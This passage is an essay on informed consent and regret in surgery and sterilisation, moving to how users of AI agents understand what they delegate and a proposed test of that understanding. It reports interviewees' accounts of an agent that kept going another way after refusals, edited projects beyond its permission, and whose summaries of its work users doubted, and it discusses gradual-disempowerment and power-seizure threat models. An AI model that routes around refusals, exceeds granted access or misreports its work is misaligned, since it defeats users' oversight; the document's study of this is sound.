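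Selection could explain some of the disappointment after reconstruction. If women's guesses about reconstruction are right on average but vary a lot, the most hopeful women will tend to choose it and then be let down. *Do Patients Mis-Predict Future Well-Being in Decisions About Breast Reconstruction After Mastectomy?* (Lee, Pignone and colleagues, 2015) gives some support for this. Women who chose reconstruction and women who didn't both predicted a worse life without it than with it, but on most questions the women who chose it predicted a bigger difference. Selection can't explain the results for women who chose to go without reconstruction, though, because it should have made them too hopeful about life without it.

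The wording of the question may also produce errors. In *Accuracy and Artifact*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argue that people can predict how strongly they will feel about an event, but that a flaw in the usual procedure makes them seem to overestimate how much it will affect their feelings in general. For example, a patient asked how happy she will be a year after a mastectomy may instead predict how happy she will be about the mastectomy.

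The numbness result is better evidence about understanding than the attractiveness result. A surgeon can tell a patient how much numbness to expect, so a patient who expects too little either didn't hear the warning or didn't apply it to herself. But nobody can tell her how attractive she will feel, and if Paul is right about transformative experiences, she may have no way to know.

According to CancerNetwork's *Patients Had Inaccurate Expectations of Well-Being After Mastectomy*, women who chose reconstruction expected to end up better off than before surgery in nearly every respect, including their appearance. Even without the follow-up, these expectations led the researchers to suspect that some of the women had confused reconstruction with cosmetic surgery.

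### Regret after sterilisation

Tubal sterilisation, in which a surgeon ties, cuts or removes both fallopian tubes, is very hard to reverse. Reversal operations exist, but Chiang, Gariepy and colleagues (2026) found in *Desire for reversal after tubal sterilization in the United States, 2006–2023* that only 0.6 percent of the women who wanted a reversal had had one.

The main American follow-up study covered 11,232 women who were sterilised between 1978 and 1987, when they were 18 to 44. Interviewers asked each woman whether she still thought sterilisation had been a good choice for her, and the researchers counted a negative answer as regret, according to Contraceptive Technology Update's *Young age a factor in sterilization regret*. In *Poststerilization regret*, Hillis and colleagues (1999) estimated that the chance of a woman expressing regret at an interview within 14 years of the operation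 was 20.3 percent for those sterilised at 30 or younger and 5.9 percent for those sterilised after 30.

Among the younger women, the chance of regret was 22.3 percent if they had the operation within a year of their youngest child's birth, but 8.3 percent if they had waited eight years or more. The women who waited probably had a better idea of whether they wanted more children. It seems unlikely that they understood sterilisation enough better to explain the difference. The young women's most common reason for regret was that they had changed their minds about the family size they wanted, and Herbert Peterson, one of the researchers, pointed out that nearly half of American marriages end in divorce.

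Suppose Dana has the operation at 25, knowing that it is permanent, and regrets it at 33 when she has a new husband who wants children. Her regret does not show whether she grasped the consequences at 25. One could say that she did and her life then changed, or that grasping them would have required her to ask what she would want if her life changed. She may have ignored that possibility, or she may have thought about it carefully and accepted the risk.

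What Dana understood on the day of the operation won't change, but her answer about regret may depend on when she is interviewed. An earlier report from the same cohort, *Regret after decision to have a tubal sterilization* (1985), found regret in 2.0 percent of women after one year and 2.7 percent after two. The Guttmacher Institute gives 7 percent within five years for women who had the operation later in the study period. Regret may also fade. In *Risk of Sterilization Regret and Age*, which uses a national survey from 2015 to 2019, 12.6 percent of women who had the operation between 21 and 30 reported regret, compared with 6.7 percent of those who had it later. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, only age at the interview predicted regret, and older women reported less of it.

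The definition of regret matters as much as the timing. That analysis puts regret at 10.2 percent overall. Chiang and colleagues used the same survey and counted every woman who would "definitely" or "probably" want a reversal. They got 26.2 percent for 2015–2017 and 22.2 percent for 2017–2019. Counting only "definitely" would lower their figure for the whole period from 2006 to 2023 from 24.6 to 13.5 percent.

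The findings also differ for women without children. In the 1999 study, they had the lowest chance of regret of any group of younger women (6.3 percent). In the surveys from 2006 to 2019, they were far more likely than mothers to want a reversal, but this result depends on very few people, because fewer than 1 percent of the sterilised women in the surveys had no children.

Regret can also come from how people were treated. *Sterilization regret in India* found that about 7 percent of women regretted the operation and that poor quality of care contributed most to their regret. The Guttmacher Institute reports more regret among American women whose relationships had been full of conflict before the operation. Some of these women may have understood the operation well but agreed to it under pressure, so their consent was informed but not fully voluntary.

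Asking a simple factual question can be more informative than measuring regret. Chiang and colleagues cite a study in which 34 percent of people who had reviewed the mandatory federal consent form still believed that the operation was reversible. Asking whether it is reversible needs a follow-up question, since a woman who has heard of reversal surgery could say "yes" while knowing that she would probably never get it.

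### The Decision Regret Scale

Many researchers measure regret with the Decision Regret Scale, which Brehaut developed in 2003. The patient rates five statements from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The most favourable answer to each earns 0 points, the least favourable earns 100, and each step between them adds 25. The score is the average. A patient who is fairly content might answer like this:

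| Statement, paraphrased | Answer | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I made the right decision | Agree | 25 |
| I regret my choice | Disagree | 25 |
| I would choose the same again | Agree | 25 |
| My choice did me a lot of harm | Neither | 50 |
| My decision was wise | Agree | 25 |

This patient thinks she decided rightly and would do it again, but she scores 30, and *Decision regret and long-term weight evolution following laparoscopic sleeve gastrectomy* classes anything above 25 as "moderate to strong regret". *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret* acknowledges that the scale has no standard cut-off, but 25 is a common one. A patient who gives the second most favourable answer to all five statements scores exactly 25, so changing one of those answers to "neither" puts her above the cut-off.

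Answers to the five statements agree well with one another, with a Cronbach's alpha between 0.81 and 0.92 according to *Relationship between decision regret, anxiety, and depression in surrogate decision-makers*. This is good evidence that the statements measure one thing, but none of them is about what the patient knew or expected. A patient who understood a rare complication, accepted the risk and then suffered it could truthfully agree that her choice did her a lot of harm.

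In the mastectomy study, women who were less happy or in more pain than they had predicted had higher regret scores, apparently by 6.3 and 8.7 points respectively. Changing one or two of the five answers by one step would raise a score by about as much. These differences don't show that the wrong predictions caused the regret, because a woman in more pain than she expected is usually in a good deal of pain, which could itself cause regret. CancerNetwork reports that wrong predictions were unrelated to how satisfied the women were with their decisions.

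### When nobody regrets anything

A lack of regret is no better as evidence of understanding, because most people who take a small risk are not harmed. If Leo joins the blood-thinner trial believing that he can't bleed, he still has a 98 percent chance, according to his consent form, of having no serious bleed and so no reason to regret joining.

People also adapt, even to results they never expected, and hard-to-reverse choices may encourage this. *Why Don't We Learn to Accurately Forecast Feelings?* (Meyvis, Ratner and Levav, 2010) cites Gilbert and Ebert's earlier finding that people don't realise how much happier they will be with a decision they can't undo. If so, some patients are content because they can't reverse their choice, whatever they understood when they made it. Sterilisation surveys have a similar problem. Chiang and colleagues suggest that women whose tubes were removed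 may not ask for a reversal because they know it is impossible.

### Knowledge, attitude and behaviour

Marteau and colleagues proposed a measure of informed choice that doesn't depend on how things turn out. It combines what a person knows about a medical test, her attitude to having it, and whether she has it. *Does a decision aid improve informed choice in mammography screening?* explains that a choice is informed only if the person has adequate knowledge and either has the test with a positive attitude to it or declines it with a negative one.

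A Dutch study, *Informed choice and routinization of the second-trimester anomaly scan*, used an adapted version for the ultrasound scan that looks for physical abnormalities in the fetus. Take an invented respondent, Anneke. She judges six statements about the scan true or false, with "I do not know" counting as wrong, and gets four right, which is just enough for good knowledge. She then rates the scan from 1 to 5 on four scales:

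- 5 for positive rather than negative
- 3 for easy rather than difficult
- 3 for not frightening rather than frightening
- 5 for reassuring rather than not reassuring

Her total is 16, which is a positive attitude because it is above 14. A total below 10 would be negative. She has the scan, so her choice is informed.

Now suppose that the evening before, Anneke thinks about what she would do if the scan found a serious heart defect. She still wants the scan, but she now finds it somewhat difficult and frightening, and changes both 3s to 2s. Her total falls to 14, which no longer counts as positive, so her choice no longer counts as informed. Her answers changed because she imagined a consequence in her own case, which appreciation requires.

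As with other short quizzes, people can pass the knowledge part by guessing. A woman who knows two of the six answers and guesses the other four has a 69 percent chance of passing. The pass mark also varies. *Choosing between Higher and Lower Resolution Microarrays* required five right answers out of seven, while the validated version it adapted used a midpoint of 4.5 on eight questions. The Dutch researchers added a measure of deliberation, but when Sprosen, Re and colleagues (2026) examined 16 systematic reviews in *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care*, they found no consensus on how to define or measure informed choice.

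Some published results need checking too. *Attitude, knowledge and informed choice towards prenatal screening for Down Syndrome* reports that 188 of 275 women acted in line with their attitude, and that 31 favoured the test but didn't have it. It also reports that, of the 219 women left after excluding those with neutral attitudes, only 31 (14.2 percent) made an informed choice and 188 did not. The matching numbers could be a coincidence, but they would also result from labelling the women who acted against their attitude "informed" and the rest "uninformed".

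If the measure were used for sterilisation, Dana's choice at 25 would count as informed, since she knew the operation was permanent, wanted it and had it. Her regret at 33 wouldn't contradict that. But the measure covers only her attitude at 25, so it can't show whether she had considered that her attitude might change.

### Writing predictions down before the choice

Researchers can't recover what people expected by asking them afterwards. Meyvis and colleagues asked supporters of John McCain, a week before the 2008 American presidential election, how happy they would be about the result a week after a win for Barack Obama. On a scale from 1 to 9, they predicted 1.89 on average. Their actual rating was 2.73, and they remembered having predicted 2.44. Memory had hidden about two-thirds of the error. (The question was about the election result both times, so the ambiguity that Levine and colleagues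 describe can't easily explain this exaggeration.)

*Understanding Patient Decision-Making in Breast Cancer Surgery* relies on patients' memories of what they expected. It reports whether pain, appearance and other results were "worse than expected" or "better than expected", but a woman who has forgotten what she expected can only compare the result with what she now thinks she expected.

A better study would ask Dana for specific predictions before the operation and keep them. Some possible questions are:

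| Question before the operation | How to score the answer | What a poor answer might show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "If you wanted another child later, what could you do?" | Immediately, against the medical facts | She thinks reversal is easy to get |
| "How many women out of 100 your age come to regret this? How likely are you to?" | Immediately for the first part, against earlier studies | She doesn't know the risk, or exempts herself from it without a reason |
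| "What might make you want another child, and how would you feel then?" | Years later, if it happens | She misjudged her own wishes, rather than being surprised by events |

Researchers can score predictions made as probabilities with the Brier score, the average of

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the predicted probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose 20 out of 100 young women come to regret the operation. If all 100 had put their chance at zero, their average score would be 0.20. If all had said 20 percent, it would be 0.16, so the better-informed group does better. For one woman the score can easily mislead. Someone who said zero and never regrets it scores a perfect 0, while an equally contented woman who gave the realistic answer scores 0.04. To assess Dana herself, a researcher would need many predictions from her, along with her reasons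 for them.

Asking for predictions could also make people think harder and choose differently. That may be good for them, but it would make the study a poor guide to what patients usually understand. Researchers could check for this by asking only a random half of the patients and comparing the choices of the two halves.

Researchers also have to decide when to stop following people up. *Relationship Between the Prognostic Expectations of Seriously Ill Patients* compared dialysis patients' expectations about their prognosis with those of their kidney doctors. The patients were more optimistic, and after a year they were more accurate, since 93 percent were still alive. By 23 months only 56 percent were alive, far fewer than the patients had expected. If the study had ended after 12 months, the patients would have seemed to understand their prospects better than their doctors did.

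## What users of AI agents understand about what they hand over

Research on users of AI agents so far consists of interviews, surveys, short experiments and companies' own records of what their users click. The agents are too new for anyone to have followed their users for 14 years, as researchers did with sterilised women.

Three studies questioned users directly. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026) asked software practitioners how they decide what an agent may do. Pochampally, An and Chen (*Assistant or Actor?*, 2026) watched students use an agent for everyday tasks. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (*What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, 2026) asked American adults which parts of their lives they would hand over. Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yan on how people supervise an agent.

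| Study | People | Task | What it measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salerno and colleagues | 18 interviewed, 115 surveyed | Describe how they use agents at work | Self-rated understanding and self-reported behaviour |
| Pochampally and colleagues | 20 computer science undergraduates | Give an agent five everyday jobs | Ratings of trust and control after each job |
| Wheeler and colleagues | 289 adults who had used AI | Judge nine imaginary scenarios each | Preferences |
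| Yan | 113 people | Supervise a simulated day of an agent's actions | Behaviour |

None of the three teams that questioned users tested their knowledge with questions that had right and wrong answers. They also didn't ask users to predict what an agent would do and then compare the predictions with what it did.

### Practitioners who understand their agents and doubt them

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code edit files and run commands on the user's computer, and they often stop to request permission first. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 84 of the 115 practitioners (73.0 percent) said they fully understood what their agents do, and one (0.9 percent) reported no understanding at all. Yet 72 (62.6 percent) doubted that agents were really taking the actions they reported, so at least 41 practitioners must have both claimed full understanding and expressed this doubt.

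The two answers don't have to conflict. An engineer who knows that an agent's summary of its own work can be wrong understands something important about the agent, so the doubters may be the better informed group. But people who reported "full understanding" may have meant only that they could read the changes the agent had made. One interviewee claimed to understand "only observable things" and not what happened internally.

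The interviewees were less confident in their understanding than the survey respondents. Almost half of the 18 interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. They answered in their own words, while the survey respondents picked from a list, and research on consent has found a similar gap between those two formats. The samples also differed, and the researchers warn against comparing them directly.

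Of the 107 respondents who continued to the permission questions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim them, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. But 70.1 percent said they pay close attention to permissions, so at least 24 people claimed close attention without claiming to read requests carefully. Some of them may check only the name of the file or the command, which can be a reasonable shortcut. A third of the respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after the requests kept looking alike.

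The practitioners' rules of thumb are mostly sensible, and they concern the damage that one action could do. Nearly all were more willing to let an agent read files than change them, 69.2 percent were less willing to let it delete anything, and 56.1 percent would never give it administrator control of the machine.

Several interviewees had nevertheless failed to predict what an agent would do with a permission. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others as well. Another refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. These accounts show how a person can understand the sentence "the agent may edit files in this folder" and still be surprised by the edits, but because they are recollections, they don't show how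 often this happens.

### Students who told an agent to send an email

Pochampally and colleagues gave students about 45 minutes each with OpenClaw, an agent that can search files, send messages and run commands on the user's computer. The students had it find a tuition deadline, email a professor, compare internship offers, plan two days of work and check which version of an assignment to submit. After each task they rated the agent on several scales from 1 to 5.

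Trust was lowest for the email task, averaging 3.10 against 3.80 to 3.95 for the others. The wish to be asked before the agent acted averaged 4.65 for the email and 2.40 to 2.85 for the other tasks. All 20 students complained that the agent had sent the message without showing it to them. The researchers call this "delegation regret", meaning regret that an agent competently did something its user would not have authorised.

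The agent probably didn't exceed its authority, though. The written task was to draft *and send* an email, and one student admitted telling the agent to send it. The students seem to have wrongly expected a preview before the email was sent. That would be useful evidence about how well people predict an agent's behaviour, but nobody recorded their expectations beforehand. The students only rated afterwards how well they had understood what the agent would do, and these ratings didn't differ significantly between tasks. The schedule task produced a clearer case of failed prediction, when eight students were surprised to find that the agent had saved a file they hadn't asked for.

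The quality of the email may also partly explain the regret. Students rated its success at 3.70, while every other task scored at least 4.30. Regret is weak evidence of what somebody grasped even when measured years after an operation, and it is weaker when measured minutes after a message was sent from a test account.

The researchers think people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, rather than when the stakes are high. They mainly compare such actions with the assignment check, which they classed as high-stakes and irreversible. But in that task the agent only identified the right file and submitted nothing. The students may simply have distinguished advice from action, and the researchers acknowledge that their design can't isolate the cause.

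An irreversible action is different from a delegation that is hard to reverse. A student can't unsend an email an agent sent for him, but he can write the next one himself. If agents write all his emails for four years, he could find it hard to go back to writing his own, even if he can take back any individual draft.

### What people say they would hand over

Wheeler and colleagues described 45 possible uses of an agent, from booking travel to support in emotional distress, and asked people how much of each task they would want it to do. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it), travel averaged 2.40 and mental health 1.51. People chose complete automation in 15 percent of their answers and no automation in 16 percent.

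Trust in the agent predicted these preferences best. With other factors held constant, each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with a preference for about half a point more automation. A person can trust an agent without understanding it, so this finding is weak evidence about whether users grasp what they hand over.

People who had already used AI for a task wanted slightly more of it automated, by 0.16 points. Each act of delegation may make the next more attractive, or people who like automation may be the first to try it. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

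The researchers conclude that people often want bounded autonomy, in which the agent does much of the work and a human keeps the final say. Some respondents said this clearly. One wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. But when people described in their own words how the agent should work, only 8.8 percent of the usable answers explicitly kept approval, review or control for the human. Others may have taken it for granted, but 8.8 percent is still the relevant figure for how many people would think to keep control without a prompt.

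### What approval records show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 percent of Claude Code's permission requests and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. A 2026 blog post, *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp*, cites a later figure of 97 percent.

A high approval rate can come from a careful user as well as a careless one. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, three of which should be refused. A user who reads every request and judges each correctly will approve 97, but so will a user who reads none and refuses three at random. Telling these users apart requires knowing which requests should have been refused.

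Anthropic arranged such a test with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, a vendor replaced one ordinary prompt with "a clearly dangerous command" and recorded whether the tester approved it, according to the company's description, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) blocked it. According to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp*, about 17 percent blocked the command early in a session, but only 5 percent did so after more than 50 prompts.

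This is the strongest evidence so far that approval can happen without understanding, but it probably overstates the problem. The testers worked in isolated environments where they had little of their own to lose. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2 percent of practitioners were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. A tester who thought nothing on the machine mattered could have read the command, understood it and approved it anyway. The fall to 5 percent may also have occurred because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Unless the vendor randomized the timing, the late group may have contained more of them. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* to support replacing most human approvals with an automatic check.

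The blog post also emphasizes that, in the records, users reject only 3 percent of single requests but 39 percent of the multi-step plans that Claude Code proposes. It infers that people are good at judging plans. They may be, but a person can also reject a plan because it is badly written or because seeing it made her want something else. The rejection rate is therefore no better than the approval rate as a measure of what users understood.

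In Yan's experiment, some participants approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some decided in advance by writing policies about which consequences to allow. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, the written policies blocked less overreach than either alternative. People mostly set their policies to "ask", so they still had to decide at the moment of action, and they then approved most of the overreach.

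### How permissions widen

Users also give agents more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic's study of Claude Code records, reposted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that, at the extreme, some users let it work for more than forty minutes at a stretch.

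Some rise in interruptions would follow simply from users switching approvals off, because they can no longer stop an unwanted action by refusing it and have to interrupt instead. The rise might also mean that experienced users have learned when to step in. According to the report, Claude Code originally required approval by default, so part of the shift away from approvals may come from people adjusting the product to preferences they already had.

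*Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* reports that by June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written their own rules for commands the agent could run without asking, and that share was growing by five percentage points every five weeks. About 43 percent of active users had rules as broad as "allow anything in Python". Python is a general programming language, and a Python program can delete a folder or post its contents online, so this rule permits nearly everything the other prompts were meant to catch. Some users will have known that and accepted it, while others may have thought they were approving a tool rather than everything one can do with it. The records look the same for both groups.

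Reviewers seem to relax in a similar way. The blog post cites *Habituation at the Gate*, a 2026 study of more than 11,000 reviews of agent-written code. As use went on, approval rates rose 14.5 percentage points and the number of comments fell 22 percent. Reviewers may have stopped looking closely, or the code may have improved.

In August 2026 Anthropic made its automatic check the default for most subscribers. A user who had handed over typing commands now also hands over approving them, unless she changes a setting. This could well be safer than approving them herself, as Anthropic argues. It is also a further transfer of authority that followed from the first, possibly without her deciding on it.

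Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report the views of 30 experts at a workshop in Valencia. The experts hold that a person oversees an agent effectively only if she can intervene, has the authority to do so, can find out what is happening, and has a procedure to follow when something goes wrong. Someone who sees only the agent's final result may lack the information she needs, because the agent may have made the mistake much earlier. This is expert opinion rather than data about users, but it explains why even an attentive person's approval may mean little.

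Checking each request wouldn't be enough for the café owner either. Suppose her agent asks before every order, and she reads every request and refuses a double delivery of oat milk. She is doing better than most of Anthropic's testers. But after two years of approving orders, she no longer knows what milk costs elsewhere. None of the requests covers this loss, because it results from all her approvals together.

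### Evidence that people lose skills

The most discussed evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen, but doctors still did some examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues reported on those unaided examinations in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. The 19 doctors in the study had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

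| | Examinations | Share that found an adenoma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three months before AI, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval roughly 1.6 to 10.5). If the AI caused the drop, a few months of using it made doctors noticeably worse at working without it.

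But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, pointed out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier and more tired. The last row of the table gives this objection some support. The examinations with AI also found fewer adenomas than the unaided ones had before, even though trials have generally found that such systems raise detection. A change that affected both groups, such as a heavier workload or a different mix of patients, would explain this, but so would a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for.

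Three months is also a short time for the doctors to lose a skill built up over 2,000 procedures. They may instead have got used to seeing a marker on the screen and looked less hard when it wasn't there. An older experiment by Skitka and colleagues, cited in *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp*, produced this effect in a flight simulator. When an automated aid failed to give a warning, people who had the aid missed 41 percent of the problems, while people who had never had one missed 3 percent. Those participants had stopped watching, since they had no time to lose a skill. The difference affects how easily a delegation can be reversed, because attention might return within days of switching the AI off, whereas a lost skill needs retraining.

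People can also fail to learn a skill at all. Salerno and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Balepur and colleagues in which students with coding agents did better at completing their initial tasks but understood the code less well. Unlike the practitioners' self-ratings, this finding concerns what people could understand, though it covers their understanding of the code and not of the consequences of delegating the work.

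An organisation can lose a skill without any individual's skills declining. The small firm that closed its bookkeeper's post lost her skills when she left, and its owner came to depend on the agent. A test of the owner's own skills would not detect the reason for that dependence.

The approval records show growing use, which is only part of dependence. A user who lets an agent run for forty minutes might still be able to do the work herself. Neither the surveys nor the student sessions tested how people managed after a month without the agent. The Polish study comes closest because it measured performance without the AI, but it did not establish what caused its results.

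### Many small transfers

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose most of their influence over society through many ordinary decisions to let AI do something, without any AI system seizing power. This is the longest-range consequence discussed in this literature, and no single user could bring it about.

The argument is that institutions serve people because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who will carry out orders. This gives ordinary people leverage even where they have no vote. If AI can do the work more cheaply, a company has a reason to use it and may lose to its competitors if it doesn't. As institutions need people less, people lose leverage over them. A government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies might resemble one funded by oil, which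 has little reason to please its citizens.

The effects could then reinforce each other. Companies that profit from AI could use the money to influence the law, and new laws could speed up the replacement of workers. Media made largely by AI could make all this seem normal. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence might become impossible to reverse, because people would have given up the means of reversing it.

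This argument is awkward for a test of grasp because everyone might understand their own decision perfectly. The café owner could correctly foresee what her agent will do to her business and judge that it is worth it. But if every other café in town does the same, the wholesaler may stop taking orders by phone, and she can no longer go back to ordering by hand even if she remembers how. She would have fully understood her own case, in the usual sense, and still not have foreseen this.

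In an online comment on the paper, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubted the argument. He finds this kind of failure implausible if developers learn to make individual AI systems do what they intend without much extra cost. People with such systems could presumably ask where things were heading and have the systems protect their interests. He worries more that a few people will use AI to seize power.

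That is a good reply for people who own something and have a capable adviser. The adviser might protect them much as a printed annual rate protects borrowers who can't work out compound interest. The reply is weaker for people whose bargaining power came from their work. Good advice won't make employers need them again, and a company that hears the warning may still feel unable to act on it alone. Much then depends on whether governments can act for everyone at once, and neither side can settle that political question by studying AI systems.

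Kulveit and colleagues are making a forecast. Companies have recorded that users approve nearly everything and widen permissions, and doctors have recorded a fall in unaided detection, though some of the causes are uncertain. Nobody has shown that people who delegate to agents become unable to take the work back, or that many such delegations reduce people's leverage over an institution. A person could reject the forecast and still understand very well what her own agent will do, so an examiner shouldn't mark her down for disagreeing.

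### Questions nobody asked about later years

None of these studies tested whether users understand the long-run effects of delegating. Wheeler and colleagues came closest. They asked people how worried they would be that life would become less exciting or fulfilling if an AI system did the task, and those who were more worried wanted slightly less automation. They also asked how much the results of the task affected people's long-term well-being or identity, but the answers were unrelated to how much automation people wanted. Neither question has a right answer, and neither covers losing a skill or being unable to take the task back.

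Yan's participants decided in advance which consequences to allow for only one simulated day. Budzyń and colleagues measured an effect over months, but they didn't report whether any of the 19 doctors had expected it.

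## How a principal's grasp of delegation to AI could be measured

Nobody seems to have built a test of whether people foresee what delegating to an AI agent will lead to. In *Beyond AI Literacy*, Verí (2026) reviewed 24 publications on measuring how competently people use generative AI, including tests of general knowledge and questionnaires about checking claims, trust and reliance. None of the validated tests for individuals covered the full range of decisions in supervising an agent, such as giving it only the access a task needs or finding independent evidence that it did what it reported.

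Verí searched selectively and judged alone what each instrument covers, so a suitable test could exist, but other researchers haven't found one either. Pochampally and colleagues wrote their own questions for the student study because no existing instrument measured people's wish to approve a particular action. Nama (2026), in *Agentic Literacy Debt*, argues that the main AI literacy frameworks cover how to judge an AI system's output but not delegation or oversight. Even the test Verí finds missing would mostly concern how someone handles an agent on a given job. For example, it would cover whether to restart a failed task, but not what a company will depend on in two years.

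Asking people how well they understand AI would be a poor substitute for testing them. In three studies that Verí combines, people's ratings of their own AI knowledge correlated at only about 0.06 with their test scores (95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.16). The exact figure is uncertain because all three studies came from one research programme and the largest reports a p-value that doesn't match its correlation. Still, the result is consistent with the weak correlations from consent questionnaires.

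The test described here is a proposal, with invented questions and an invented company. Nobody has tried it.

### Facts, sums and forecasts

An examiner can mark some answers about a delegation immediately, but others only after waiting to see what happens.

| Content | Example | Source of the right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts of the mandate | Which bank accounts can the agent pay from? | The agent's settings and the written policy |
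| Consequences that follow by calculation | If its tasks grow by 15 percent a month, how many will it have in two years? | Arithmetic |
| Uncertain effects | Will the staff still be able to send invoices without it next year? | Events, if they ever settle the question |

An examiner can test whether a principal knows the facts of a mandate only if someone has written them down. In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) propose an Agentic Delegation Policy, a document that sets out an agent's purpose, its authority in graduated tiers, the information it uses, and how people check it. They also want developers to specify how control returns to people. The proposal is meant for software developers, but the document could also provide most of an examiner's answer key.

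Many organisations probably have no answer key for such a test, which would itself be an important finding for an examiner. According to *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), organisations rarely record who authorised what, or capture the unwritten methods that make up competent work.

The examiner should also check the policy against the agent's real settings. Nama writes that permissions usually carry over from one session to the next and that people rarely revoke them, which produces a "ratchet effect". Nama offers no data on this, but it fits the records of users widening Claude Code's permissions. A policy from last year might say that the agent can only read invoices when it can now pay them, and an examiner who relied on it would mark outdated answers as correct.

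### Questions for a veterinary company

Suppose Ruth manages the office work of a company with 12 veterinary clinics. An AI agent runs ten of the company's processes, including vaccine orders, invoices and staff rotas. An examiner could ask her questions like these.

| What the question tests | Question | A good answer | A poor answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognition | "True, false or unsure: the agent can change vaccine supplier without asking anyone." | "True", if the settings allow it | "False" |
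| Explanation | "Tell a new clinic manager what the agent can do with our money." | "It pays bills under £2,000 by itself. I approve the rest." | "It handles payments." |
| Prediction | "If the agent takes on 15 percent more processes every month, how many will it run in two years?" | "About 286", or "far more than it sounds, so I'd use a spreadsheet" | "46" |
| Her own case against a similar one | "Out of 100 companies like yours, how many couldn't send invoices for a week if the agent stopped? How likely is that at yours?" | Two similar figures, or a difference she can justify | "Forty. But it wouldn't happen here." |
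| Taking the task back | "The agent stops for good on Monday morning. Who does what by Friday?" | Names, passwords, suppliers' phone numbers, and what comes first | "We'd go back to the old way." |

The right answer should be "true" for half of the recognition questions and "false" for the other half, so that a habit of agreeing doesn't help, and the examiner should correct the group's average for guessing. Two people could mark each explanation 0, 1 or 2, as in the MacCAT-CR. A Portuguese study, *Psychosocial Predictors of Healthcare Decision-Making Capacity in Older Adults*, used the same marks in a 19-question interview about an imaginary patient with knee arthritis. Ruth, however, should answer about her own company, because she could describe an imaginary company's risks perfectly and still believe they don't apply to hers.

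The comparison with similar companies is meant to reveal that exemption. A difference between the two figures isn't necessarily a mistake. If Ruth says that her staff send the invoices by hand one week in every quarter, she has a good reason to think her company safer than most. If she says only that her people are resourceful, the examiner should ask what they would do on the first morning.

Before any of this, the examiner could ask Ruth a broad question about her experience. The survey in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) asked people to recall handing a task to an agent and whether anything went wrong or did "not work as you expected". Her answer would show which dangers she thinks of without being prompted.

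Ruth's plan for taking a task back needs to cover more than her own staff. Jenkins and colleagues warn that when a user withdraws permission partway through a job, other agents may carry on as if they still had permission, and companies that have received the user's data may keep it. In their example, an agent gives a restaurant someone's address but fails to get a table, and the restaurant still has the address after the agent tries elsewhere. If a supplier's agent now takes Ruth's vaccine orders, switching off her agent might leave a standing order in place, so a good plan would include calling the supplier.

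Verí suggests changing a premise halfway through a task to see how people respond. Ruth's examiner could let her finish the plan and then tell her that the bookkeeper, the only person who remembers the old invoicing routine, has resigned. Someone who has memorised the plan will struggle more with this than someone who understands the reason for each step.

The company can also hold a rehearsal, in which the examiner picks one process at random and the staff run it for a day without the agent. This partly checks Ruth's answer to the planning question, because it can show that her estimate was wrong. One rehearsal of one process is a small sample, but it is better evidence than her confidence.

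### Ten processes that become 286

Suppose each process takes two staff-days to restore, because someone has to find the current prices, write down the steps and get new passwords. If the number of processes grows by 15 percent a month, then after *t* months it is

10 × 1.15^*t*

A person who thinks in straight lines adds 15 percent of the original ten, or 1.5 processes, every month.

| Month | Processes | Staff-days to restore them | Straight-line guess | Staff-days on that guess |
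| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 23 | 46 | 19 | 38 |
| 12 | 54 | 108 | 28 | 56 |
| 18 | 124 | 248 | 37 | 74 |
| 24 | 286 | 572 | 46 | 92 |

This is an example of exponential-growth bias in office work. Three people working 20 days a month on nothing else would need about six weeks by the straight-line guess, but nine and a half months by the correct figure.

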